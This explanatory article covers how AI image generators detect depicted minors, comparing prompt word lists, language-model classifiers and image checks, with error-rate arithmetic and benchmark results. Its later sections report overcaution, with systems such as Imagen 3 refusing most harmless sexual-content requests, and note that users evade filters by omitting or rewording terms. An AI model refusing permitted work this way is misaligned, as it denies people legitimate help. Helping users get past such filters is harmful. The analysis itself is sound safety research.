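# Detecting depicted minors in AI image generation: age words in the prompt versus age classification of the image

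## Two places to look for a child: the request and the picture

An image generator is a program that produces a new picture from a written request, the prompt. Companies that offer one to the public generally forbid sexual images of anyone under 18. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), for example, bars users from exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under that age. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) notes that most jurisdictions make it a criminal offence to create, hold or share child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that several, including the United Kingdom, apply the ban to AI-generated images whether or not they depict a real child.

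To enforce the rule, an operator has to work out whether a picture depicts a minor, and can check at two points. A prompt-side check tests the user's request for language such as "toddler" or "school uniform" before any image exists. An output-side check tests the face, body and setting in the generated image before the user sees it.

### One request, from prompt to user

Suppose a user types "a student reading under a tree". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how one commercial system handles such a request. A large language model first checks the request against the company's policies, and the system refuses requests that violate them. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, can process both text and images. It then checks everything about to enter the image generator, including any photograph the user has uploaded for editing. After the generator makes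 the picture, the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it.

The student under the tree passes at every stage. The card describes each stage as a general policy check with no separate test of age, so any judgement of how old the student looks is part of a wider judgement about the request or the picture. The stage at which a check happens still matters, because refusing a request at the first check prevents the picture from being made, while the last check can only block a picture that the operator's machines have already produced.

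The words of the request leave most of the picture open. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write a text-to-image model as a function

x = M(p, z)

where p is the prompt, z is a long list of random numbers, normally drawn afresh for each image, and x is the picture. If p stays the same and z changes, the picture changes. The student may come out as a nine-year-old with a satchel or as a doctoral candidate with grey in his beard, and both are fair renderings of the words.

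If, hypothetically, 30 of every 100 pictures from this prompt show someone who looks under 18, a prompt-side check must still make the same decision for all 100, because the request is identical each time. At best, it can estimate the 30% chance. An output-side check can make a separate decision for each picture, but it must estimate age from the pixels, which is hard for different reasons.

Captions of ordinary photographs can also leave out the age of the people pictured. Kireev and colleagues found pictures of children on the web with captions such as "athletes racing during the national trials at stadium", which is accurate but doesn't indicate that the athletes are minors.

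### Age is half of the decision

If the student turns out to look eleven, that alone is not a problem. Children appear in birthday cards, textbooks and family portraits, and an operator that blocked every picture of a child would make many false blocks, meaning refusals of requests or images that break no rule. Most of the rules apply only when the person appears to be under 18 and the content is sexual. United States law has this form. Creţu and colleagues split its definition of CSAM into two concepts, "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct", and a picture must contain both to meet the definition.

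An age check therefore supplies only half of a decision, and the effect of its mistakes depends on the other half, which is whether the picture is sexual. If the check classifies a 25-year-old woman working at her desk as a teenager, the picture still goes through because it has no sexual content. The same mistake about an adult nude would wrongly block the picture on a service that allows adult nudity. The effect of missing a child also depends on the picture's sexual content and the service's rules. On a service that refuses all sexual images, the age check rarely changes whether a picture is blocked, but it still affects what happens to the user. OpenAI, for example, reports attempts to generate CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and bans the account.

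Creţu and colleagues chose to study the detection of children partly because "child" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". An age check is also more reusable than a check for sexual content. YouTube and TikTok, for instance, restrict content that shows minors drinking or smoking, so a platform may use the same age check to enforce several rules.

### Why apparent age is the test

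A person in a generated picture has no date of birth, so their only age is apparent age, the age a viewer would give them.

English law reached this position well before the current image generators existed. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, covers the "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made by computer graphics or otherwise. The law treats such an image as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression despite some adult physical characteristics. Drawings, cartoons and other images that would not pass for photographs fall under a separate offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which uses a similar test of impression and expressly includes imaginary children.

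The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, applies the 1978 definition to AI output. According to its *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, prosecutors should consider whether the image would look like a photograph if printed, and a high-quality generated image may meet that standard. The jury then decides age as a question of fact. The courts do not admit expert evidence on age because they hold that jurors can judge without it whether somebody looks like a child.

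A check therefore cannot rely on a prompt that gives the character an adult age if the picture leaves the impression of a child. The benchmark for a machine is the judgement of ordinary viewers, so researchers can reasonably build a test set by asking people what they see in pictures. Creţu and colleagues point out that the legal status of fictional depictions varies around the world and that lawyers still dispute the status of some AI-generated material.

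### Four measures of error

Studies of these checks report their results in four quantities.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of images showing a child that the check flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without a child that the check flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really show a child.
- Prevalence is the share of all images that really show a child.

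TPR and FPR describe the check on a given kind of picture. Precision depends on prevalence as well:

precision = (TPR × prevalence) / (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

Take a check with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and run it on two invented collections of 10,000 images each.

| | Children common | Children rare |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing a child | 1,000 | 100 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 1% |
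| Images of children flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Other images flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 64% | 14% |

The check is the same in both columns and misses one child in five in each. But in the second collection, six out of seven flags are mistakes because there are so many more pictures without children that the check can wrongly flag. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. For example, flagging pictures by coin flip gives a precision equal to the prevalence, because it flags half the pictures with children and half of those without.

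In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for possible CSAM, judging age and sexual content together rather than age alone. In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reported the company's estimate that the new tool would send 48% fewer images to reviewers than its existing system and still find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number among 52% as many flagged images would raise precision by a factor of about 1.9, which agrees with the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

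According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags on production images as previously unknown CSAM. This figure measures precision; working out how many abusive images the classifier missed would require its true positive rate (TPR). Even limited figures like this are scarce. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new material, and they call OpenAI's publication of evaluation details rare.

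### The two labelled datasets

Public evidence about detecting age comes mostly from two sets of images that researchers labelled by hand. Kireev and colleagues built the larger one, the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD), because the public datasets for detecting minors had no captions and contained only images with visible faces. Some age-estimation datasets were also unsuitable because they grouped people into bands such as 10–19 or 15–20, which include both minors and adults.

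The images came from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a Google collection of 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up captions. About 2.27 million were still online when the researchers downloaded them in September 2024. Only 5.3% of those had a caption with a plain word for a child, such as "boy" or "toddler", so labelling a random sample would have meant labelling many pictures of landscapes and furniture. The researchers therefore used an object detector to find the pictures with people in them, 42% of the total, and drew 10,000 of these at random.

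Two of the researchers labelled every picture without relying on its caption. They had to choose "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that at least one person shown was under 18. They judged apparent age and did not look up who the person was. Statues, drawings and cartoon characters counted. So did partly visible bodies and poor-quality images, if the annotator could still identify a child. These rules are close to the law, which can still cover an image when the face is hidden or the subject is imaginary.

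The two annotators labeled 1,675 images as showing a child and 8,262 as not, and could not agree on 63. Children appear in 16.9% of the agreed images. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and conclude that the task depends only weakly on personal opinion. That conclusion may be too strong, because the annotators discussed their disagreements before fixing the final labels, and a kappa of 0.98 results from counting only the 63 disputes that remained. It shows that the annotators could nearly always agree after discussion, but not how often their first impressions matched. The evaluation also excludes the 63 disputed images, which are few but presumably also the hardest for a detector to classify.

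Creţu and colleagues labelled the second set, LAION-Face-2k, by the same method. It has 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a large web collection in which every image contains a detected face and the captions have had little cleaning. Of these, 237 show a child, 1,748 do not and 15 are disputed, a prevalence of 11.9%. Because every picture has a face, the set suits detectors that estimate age from faces better than ICCWD does. With only 237 images of children, however, a measured TPR of 85% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, against about 1.7 for ICCWD, so a narrow lead on this set is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

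Neither set reproduces the conditions inside an image generator. Precision measured on ICCWD applies to a collection already narrowed to pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues estimate that about 7% of images across the whole of CC3M include children, and the share in a generator's output depends on what its users request. CC3M also dates from 2018, before the current generators, so it tests detectors on older web images rather than generated ones. Captions differ from prompts, too, because a caption describes an existing picture, usually for a reader, while a prompt is written before the picture exists, by someone who may have reasons to leave things out. Kireev and colleagues regard their caption results as an upper bound because the captions in CC3M are unusually clean. It seems sensible to treat those results as at least as optimistic for prompts from users who want to avoid a filter.

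### Why researchers test on ordinary pictures

Both datasets consist of general web pictures labelled only for age, although the work's urgent purpose is to stop sexual images of children. Most researchers have little choice under the law. English courts interpret "making" an indecent image so broadly that it includes downloading one to a screen or opening it as an email attachment. According to the CPS, the "legitimate reason" defence covers possession and distribution but not making. The defences that cover making are for people working in criminal justice and the intelligence services, and for the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

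OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it is illegal in the United States to red-team a model (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses) with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. Creţu and colleagues also ruled out experiments on such material for legal and ethical reasons, and used a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses.

The published error rates for age detection come from photos taken at weddings, sports grounds and film premieres. Most outside researchers cannot lawfully measure whether those rates hold for sexual images, where pose, framing and the amount of the body on view may all be different. A company can get closer by using images that its moderators have to review anyway. OpenAI did this, and reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of its classifier's flags. But that figure covers age and sexual content together, so the error rate for age alone cannot be calculated from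 it.

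## How a prompt filter infers age from words

A prompt filter uses lexical age cues to estimate the chance that the image will show a minor. These cues are words and phrases that raise that chance, some almost to certainty and others only slightly. Methods for finding them differ mainly in how much of the surrounding sentence they use.

### Ages, roles and bodies

Stated ages and age nouns are the strongest cues. A request for a nine-year-old specifies the age that the filter is meant to estimate, and a request for a child gives nearly the same information less precisely. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the words refer to. The age may describe something other than a person, such as a nine-year-old whisky, or the child may be someone's adult son or may not appear in the image.

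Words for roles and settings indicate age indirectly. "Classroom" raises the probability that the prompt describes a minor, because classrooms usually contain pupils and pupils are usually minors, but the prompt could also describe a teacher alone in a classroom. "Uniform" is even weaker evidence, since nurses, pilots and soldiers wear uniforms. "Schoolgirl" names a role, but nearly everyone in that role is under 18, so it is almost as strong an indicator as an age noun.

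Body and appearance words have the least effect on the probability that the subject is a minor. "Petite" describes a build, and clothing shops use it as a size range for short adult women. The word alone is poor evidence of age, though it may add a little when other cues in the request already suggest a minor.

### Searching for letters and searching for words

The simplest filter checks the prompt against a fixed word list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of unsafe requests to image generators, describes keyword matching as a common way to identify risky prompts. The benchmark builds its own lists by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o each risky prompt with its category, having the model extract representative keywords, and counting which ones appear most often.

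Creţu and colleagues looked up synonyms for "child" and "minor" in four dictionaries. They separated the words that refer only to young people from those that also have other meanings, and made three lists from these words.

- The shortest has two terms, "child" and its plural, and serves as a baseline.
- The middle list has 211 terms. It adds the unambiguous synonyms and a few ambiguous ones that people mostly use for minors, and its purpose is to find many children with few false positives.
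- The longest has 556 terms. It adds the remaining ambiguous synonyms, along with stated ages up to seventeen, to reduce the number of misses.

Plurals, alternative spellings and common misspellings account for part of the length. The researchers then ran each list with two matching methods.

Substring matching converts the text to lower case and flags it if any term on the list appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. If an operator's list includes "petite", the filter flags the prompt "a farmer with a big appetite" because "appetite" ends in "petite". Matching inside words can also be useful, because the entry "schoolgirl" also matches "schoolgirls" without a second entry for the plural.

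To match whole words, the program converts the text to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces and splits the result into words. It also forms every pair and triple of neighbouring words, so that terms of two or three words can match. It prepares the list of terms in the same way and flags the text if any item appears in both. "Appetite" no longer matches "petite", so the prompt about the farmer passes. However, each plural and each spelling needs its own entry, which is one reason such lists run to hundreds of terms.

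Neither method uses the rest of the sentence. "A petite grandmother" contains "petite" as a whole word, so a filter that blocks on any match would refuse the prompt. A plain word list also gives every entry the same weight, so "petite" counts as much as a stated age of nine. The operator can adjust it only by adding or removing terms.

### Reading the whole request

A language model takes the whole request as its input, so "grandmother" can outweigh "petite". Creţu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without any further training. They gave it one caption at a time and told it to answer yes or no.

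The model was tested with three versions of the instruction. The first, used earlier by Kireev and colleagues, was to judge whether the caption refers to a child. The second was to judge whether the picture was more likely than not to contain a child, defined as anyone under 18, real or fictional. The third was the same as the second but also required the model to explain its reasoning before answering.

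The first two questions are different tasks. "Does this refer to a child?" is about the words, and a sensible reader could say no to a caption that mentions only a classroom. Answering "Is there probably a child in the picture?" means guessing about the image, so roles and settings become evidence. When Kireev and colleagues reviewed the children that DeepSeek missed with the first instruction, they found captions about high school students standing by a locker, students with their teacher, and a happy family on a beach, where a child is likely but unstated. They think the model answered no whenever a caption didn't mention children explicitly, which would also explain why it raised so few false alarms.

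### Results on captions

Neither team had a set of labelled prompts, so both tested their checks on the captions of labelled pictures. They scored each result against the label, which annotators had assigned from the picture alone. Even a correct reading of the caption therefore counts as a miss if the caption leaves out the child, and as a false positive if it mentions a child who isn't in the picture.

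The table gives the caption-only results that Creţu and colleagues report, including the earlier DeepSeek run. All figures are percentages.

| Check on the caption | ICCWD: TPR | ICCWD: FPR | LAION-Face-2k: TPR | LAION-Face-2k: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Child" and plural, whole words | 10.6 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| "Child" and plural, substrings | 10.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 211 terms, whole words | 39.5 | 3.6 | 28.3 | 2.7 |
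| 211 terms, substrings | 40.9 | 6.9 | 28.7 | 4.9 |
| 556 terms, whole words | 46.0 | 6.7 | 32.5 | 4.2 |
| 556 terms, substrings | 57.0 | 24.7 | 37.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, "refers to a child" | 45.9 | 3.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, "picture contains a child" | 58.6 | 6.2 | 57.0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with explanation | 58.8 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 7.0 |

Only about one in ten ICCWD pictures that show a child has "child" or "children" in its caption. Longer word lists find more of these pictures, but even a list of 556 terms, matched as whole words, misses more than half. Matching the same terms as substrings finds 57.0% of them but also flags a quarter of the pictures without children.

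DeepSeek with an explanation finds slightly more children than the longest list with substrings, and makes about a quarter as many false positives. It also finds more children and makes fewer false positives than the 556 terms matched as whole words. Context clearly helps on these captions, but DeepSeek is still far from finding every child, because a large share of the captions give a reader no reason to expect one.

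The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Replacing the question about the caption with the question about the picture raised DeepSeek's TPR on ICCWD from 45.9% to 58.6% and nearly doubled its FPR. Also asking for an explanation changed almost nothing on ICCWD but raised the TPR on LAION-Face-2k by 10.5 percentage points. That gain is about 25 of 237 pictures, so its size is uncertain.

An operator's instructions for a product also affect how a model interprets age words. According to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, xAI's published rules for its chatbot Grok forbid help with CSAM but require the model to assume good intent. Under those rules, two common age nouns do not necessarily imply that a person is underage. A model that follows this rule treats those nouns as weak cues, whereas a word list would treat them as matches.

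The word lists did worse on LAION-Face-2k than on ICCWD, while DeepSeek with an explanation did better. Names may be part of the reason. ICCWD's captions come from CC3M, which has general nouns such as "actor" in place of names, while the LAION captions have had little cleaning. A language model may be able to identify a named performer as a child, which a list of synonyms can't do. Creţu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and with 237 children in the set, some of the difference could be due to chance.

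Word lists are much faster than DeepSeek. Whole-word matching with 556 terms took about 72 microseconds per caption. DeepSeek, accessed over the internet, took 7.3 seconds with an explanation, about 100,000 times as long, and 4.3 seconds without one. Its price is less of an obstacle, since it costs roughly 43 dollars per million captions. Seven seconds is a long delay to add to every request when users are waiting for their images, although an operator could presumably shorten it by running a smaller model on its own machines.

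### The likelihood ratio

TPR and FPR together determine how much a match should change one's estimate. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

likelihood ratio = TPR / FPR

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a check flags pictures with a child divided by the rate at which it flags pictures without one. A ratio of 1 means a flag carries no information, and a ratio below 1 means a flag lowers the probability that the picture shows a child.

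To use the ratio, express the starting probability as odds, the chance that the picture shows a child divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds after a flag are then

odds after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds before

In ICCWD, 1,675 pictures show a child and 8,262 don't, so the starting odds that a picture shows a child are about 0.20. The word "child", matched as a whole word, has a ratio of 10.6/0.3, or about 35. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%, which agrees with the precision that Creţu and colleagues measured. The next table repeats the calculation for the other whole-word lists, the longest list with substring matching, and DeepSeek, and adds a hypothetical collection in which 1% of pictures show a child.

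| Check on the caption | Likelihood ratio | Precision on ICCWD | Precision if 1% show a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Child" and plural, whole words | 35 | 88% | 26% |
| 211 terms, whole words | 11 | 69% | 10% |
| 556 terms, whole words | 6.9 | 58% | 7% |
| 556 terms, substrings | 2.3 | 32% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with explanation | 10 | 67% | 9% |

The ratio of 35 is approximate. Because the FPR is rounded to 0.3%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 30 to 42, and the FPR is based on only about two dozen false positives. The two-term list also misses nine children in ten, so it isn't a good filter despite its high ratio.

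The ratio is most useful for judging additions to a list. With whole-word matching throughout, going from two terms to 211 adds 28.9 points of TPR and 3.3 points of FPR, a ratio of about 8.8 for the new matches. Going from 211 to 556 terms adds 6.5 points and 3.1 points, a ratio of about 2.1. A match becomes weaker evidence as the list extends into words with other meanings. The 2.1 is an average over matches that probably vary widely, because the longest list mixes stated ages, which should be very strong cues, with words that seldom refer to a minor.

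Then comes the switch from whole words to substrings. With the 556-term list it adds 11.0 points of TPR and 18.0 points of FPR:

11.0 / 18.0 ≈ 0.6

This adds about 184 pictures that show a child and about 1,490 false positives. Only 11% of the added matches show a child, compared with 16.9% of the whole dataset, so an operator would find more children by flagging the same number of captions at random from the full set.

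It is fairer to compare the added matches with the captions that whole-word matching lets through, because whole-word matching has already picked out many of the children. About 10.5% of those captions belong to pictures of children, almost the same as the 11% among the added matches, so substring matching finds additional children about as well as choosing at random from those captions. On LAION-Face-2k, switching to substrings adds 5.1 points of TPR and 10.6 of FPR, a ratio of about 0.5, though only a dozen of the added matches there are children. Neither comparison gives an operator a reason to use substring matching with a long word list. With "child" alone the choice hardly matters, since few unrelated words contain it.

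An unflagged caption is also some evidence that the picture doesn't contain a child. The corresponding ratio is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), which for DeepSeek with an explanation is 41.2/94.1, or 0.44. A "no" from DeepSeek lowers the probability of a child in an ICCWD picture from 16.9% to about 8%, while the absence of the word "child" lowers it only to about 15%.

The same arithmetic shows how weak cues combine. Creţu and colleagues built their lists from names for young people and stated ages, so their results don't show how much "uniform" or "petite" raises the chance that a request will produce a minor. In an invented example, if that chance starts at 10% and the ratios are 3 for "uniform" and 4 for "classroom", the first word raises it to 25% and the second to 57%. The true figure would be lower, because the multiplication treats the cues as independent, while school uniforms and classrooms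 tend to appear together. If the request continues "worn by the retired headmistress", the chance should fall steeply. A language model can in principle make these corrections, which a word list can't, but nobody sees the ratios it uses, if it uses anything like them.

### From captions to prompts

All these figures come from captions of existing pictures. On requests for new ones, the error rates could be higher or lower.

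A prompt filter may well detect more children in ordinary requests than the table suggests. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy on a swing can write "a sunny afternoon in the park" because readers can see the boy, but someone who wants a generator to draw him generally has to ask for him. Users who expect a refusal have an incentive to leave the age out. The filter's TPR will therefore depend on who is using the service, and a single figure measured on captions cannot represent both groups.

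Any filter that blocks on a single match is also more likely to flag a longer prompt by mistake, because each additional sentence could contain an accidental match, and a prompt may run to a paragraph. If a prompt were five times as long as a typical ICCWD caption, and each fifth were an independent draw, the longest word list with substring matching, at 24.7% per caption, would flag 1 − 0.753⁵, or about 76%, of the requests that produce no child. The whole-word version, at 6.7%, would flag about 29%. These numbers probably overstate the effect, because real prompts repeat themselves and stay on one subject.

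The correct answer is also harder to define for a prompt than for a caption. A caption belongs to one picture, which either shows a child or doesn't, while a single prompt can produce a minor in 30 pictures out of 100. To label prompts, researchers would have to generate several pictures from each one, have people judge them all, and decide what share must show an apparent minor for a flag to count as correct. The prompt filter's FPR depends on the share they choose.

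### Classifiers built to judge requests

Operators can also use language models trained specifically for moderation. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety in Arabic-language models, describes several of them. Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm. One version classifies the complete text, while another updates its label with every token, the word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts images as well as text, and labels them safe or unsafe with a category. Both models can classify users' requests as well as a model's replies.

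The categories don't isolate age. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the definitions in 17 such schemes. OpenAI's moderation model has one category for sexual content and another, "sexual/minors", for sexual content that includes someone under 18. Llama Guard has separate categories for child sexual exploitation and erotica. When a request is plainly sexual, the choice between the two categories depends largely on age, and on a service that permits adult content, that choice determines whether the request goes through. But a classifier can correctly pass "a student reading under a tree" without judging how old the student is. Such a model can therefore score well overall and still judge age poorly.

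An overall score can also hide weaknesses. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful requests, each written in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Child sexual exploitation was one of their twelve categories. They found that when the dialect changed, a model's safety in some categories could depart from the overall trend, which the total score concealed. They used safeguard models to judge the replies, so their results give no error rates for screening requests. They also point out that developers build most safeguard models mainly for English, and the word lists of Creţu and colleagues are in English too. An operator who serves other languages can't assume that a safeguard model or a word list will perform as it does in English.

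*InGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that sits inside the image generator. Before it draws anything, a generator converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each token in its context and then steer the picture. InGuard averages these into a single list:

ē = (Σ mᵢeᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. A small neural network then assigns risk levels from ē. The check reuses embeddings that the generator has to compute anyway, which avoids most of the delay that DeepSeek adds. InGuard rates prompts for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. It has no rating for minors, so it is unclear whether averaged embeddings preserve enough detail to separate a petite adult from a child.

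Because the law limits child-safety testing, the AI company Reflection tested its language model only with text that testers may legally use, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Child-protection specialists helped write the requests. Some were harmful and others deliberately innocent, such as a parent asking how to recognise grooming or a person disclosing abuse. A test needs both kinds because harmful requests alone can measure only the true positive rate. With a language model, the danger lies in the written reply, but a developer of image generators could build a set of requests in the same way.

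OpenAI ran automated tests on the entire set of safeguards around ChatGPT Images 2.0, an earlier version of its image generator. Such tests are useful for measuring how often a harmful picture reaches a user. They are less informative about the prompt filter, because a later check may block what the filter missed, and a good overall result does not show which check blocked the harmful pictures.

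## Innocent requests that word filters block

A word filter can refuse a harmless request because a listed term appears inside a longer word, because a word has a second meaning, or because the request is for an innocent picture of a child. Better matching helps with the first two problems but not the third, such as when a school wants pictures of its pupils.

### How harmless requests match

Substring matching makes the crudest errors. Creţu and colleagues give the example of "brat", a word for a badly behaved child, which matches a request for an office celebration because "celebration" contains those letters. Matching only whole words prevents these errors, and on ICCWD it removed nearly three-quarters of the longest list's false positives.

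Whole-word matching doesn't help when a listed word has another sense. A clothes shop that asks for pictures of its petite range wants a short adult model. "Minor" can mean a child in law or describe a musical scale, so a list that contains it also matches "a pianist practising a minor scale". Family words cause a similar problem, since a portrait of a man with his son may show a 75-year-old beside a 50-year-old.

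A language model can use the whole caption as context, but it can still make these mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 270 ICCWD captions when instructed to judge whether each caption refers to a child. Kireev and colleagues print three of them: one about a photo of a "baby bump", one describing a loft "with twins" (presumably beds), and one mentioning something that every kid should see. None of the three pictures shows a child, and the researchers think that child-related keywords probably caused the errors. The baby bump example is debatable because a caption about an unborn baby arguably does refer to a child, although a reader would picture a pregnant adult.

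The remaining false blocks occur when a filter correctly recognises that a prompt asks for a child, but the request is innocent. For example, a retailer needs a school-uniform catalogue, a grandmother wants a family portrait in watercolour, and a lecturer needs a drawing of how to examine a toddler's ears. A filter that refuses every request for a child will refuse all three, and one that recognises such requests more accurately will refuse them more reliably.

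The error rates that the two teams published don't include these refusals. Their tests measure whether a check finds children, so a flag on the caption of a uniform catalogue counts as a true positive if a child is modelling the uniform. The longest list's false positive rate of 6.7% therefore excludes everyone who innocently asked for an image of a child, and it shouldn't be read as the share of innocent users who would be refused.

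### How many flags are right

The longest list, matched as whole words, finds 46.0% of the children in ICCWD, with a precision of about 58%. If only 1% of items showed a child, precision would fall to about 6.5%, and about 14 of every 15 flagged requests would not produce an image of a child. Precision on a general-purpose generator may be closer to this lower figure, because its users also ask for logos, landscapes and kitchen designs.

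Both percentages measure the detection of children, not of violations. Far fewer flags identify a rule-breaking request, because most pictures of children break no rule. If, for illustration, one in 100 of the requests that would produce a child were for a sexual picture, only about one flag in 1,500 would identify a violation at 1% prevalence.

### Requiring a sexual cue as well

Operators usually fix this by blocking a request only if it contains both an age cue and a sexual cue, because the rule forbids the combination. The requests for the uniform catalogue, the family portrait and the pianist then pass.

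The table continues the invented example with a million requests. In this example, a second check, for sexual language, flags 70% of the violating requests and 2% of all others, and the two checks make mistakes independently.

| What the request would produce | Requests | Blocked on an age cue alone | Blocked only with both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual picture of a child | 100 | 46 | 32 |
| A harmless picture of a child | 9,900 | 4,554 | 91 |
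| No child | 990,000 | 66,330 | 1,327 |

False blocks fall from about 70,900 to about 1,400, a factor of 50, but 14 of the 46 violations that the age cue alone would have stopped get through. A service with general users has good reason to accept this tradeoff, since few companies would turn away 7% of all requests. On a service built for adult content, hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for a child, so the operator can block on the age cue alone and affect few honest users.

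In the 14 lost violations, the prompt either has no sexual wording or has wording that the second check doesn't recognise. Some users leave such wording out deliberately. In other cases the generator adds a pose or a state of undress that nobody requested, because the prompt specifies only part of the picture. When a user uploads a photograph for editing, the sexual element may be in the photograph. A rule about word combinations can't catch a sexual element that isn't in the prompt, so the operator has to rely on a check of the images.

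The combined rule also still blocks some innocent requests, because they contain both cues for good reasons. A leaflet on breastfeeding has to mention a breast and a baby. A medical illustrator drawing the stages of puberty needs age words and anatomical words in the same sentence.

### Measured refusals of harmless requests

The 2% in the table is a guess, and it is much too low for harmless requests that sound sexual. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) measured how often image generators refuse harmless requests in nine categories, including violence, privacy and sexual content.

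The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write the requests, mostly by converting harmless questions from an existing test of chatbots. The same model then removed any request that looked harmful. People checked a sample of 100 from each category, and in every category more than 92% of the requests that Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers also ran each request eight times through an open model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough, which left 4,600. For most systems they tested 200 requests from each category and wrote a harmful counterpart for nearly all of these.

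The results for sexual content are below, in per cent.

| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0 | 99.5 |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 36.5 | 100.0 |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer interface | 34.0 | 98.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 16.5 |

The first four systems refused practically every harmful request, yet Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless ones as DALL-E 3. Much of Imagen's over-refusal in this category therefore did not make it safer on the plainly harmful requests in the test. Cheng and colleagues attribute DALL-E's better balance to a text filter that uses a language model. This fits the caption results, where a language model made fewer false positives than a long word list, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the filter is responsible.

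Across all nine categories, the systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Average refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion to 51.7% for DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. The same model refused only 18.5% through the developer interface. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy to the general public, which would make much of the over-refusal a business decision rather than a technical limit.

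FLUX1.1 Pro appears to malfunction in the category of illegal activities, where it refused 72.5% of the harmless requests and 58.4% of the harmful ones, so a refusal was slight evidence that the request was harmless. DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT showed the same reversal, refusing 74% of the harmless requests and 67% of the harmful ones, but the researchers tested it on only 100 requests of each kind, so chance could explain the gap.

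These percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers selected requests that another model had refused. They also measure whole systems, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion, which check the finished picture, so those two systems' refusals aren't evidence about word filters. The benchmark has no category for minors, and its generators date from 2023 and 2024. It does show that harmless requests near a forbidden subject can fail very often, and a request for a picture for a breastfeeding leaflet is that kind of request.

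Some refusals served a purpose, because an innocent request can still produce a picture that breaks the rules. Stable Diffusion let through nearly all the harmless sexual-content requests, and for 6% of them it made a picture that at least two of three vision models classified as harmful.

Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini reword the refused requests. DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT then refused 7.0% of the sexual-content requests, down from 36.5%, and Imagen 3 refused 50.5%, down from 68.0%. But only 66.2% of the reworded requests kept their original meaning. Rewording seems especially unsuited to age words, because someone who wants a picture of a toddler's birthday party doesn't want one of adults.

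Wrong refusals can cause public embarrassment. Cheng and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that Gemini refused to draw white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. That complaint was about race, but the refused words were as ordinary as "schoolgirl" or "baby".

### Whether "girl" and "teenage" mean a minor

On a service that allows adult content, a word filter can block an openly sexual request solely because it contains a common noun such as "girl".

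The dispute over the rules for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, concerns the age words "teenage" and "girl". In January 2026, Ars Technica highlighted the rule that neither word necessarily implies that a person is underage. Under the rules, the model should also not make worst-case assumptions without evidence.

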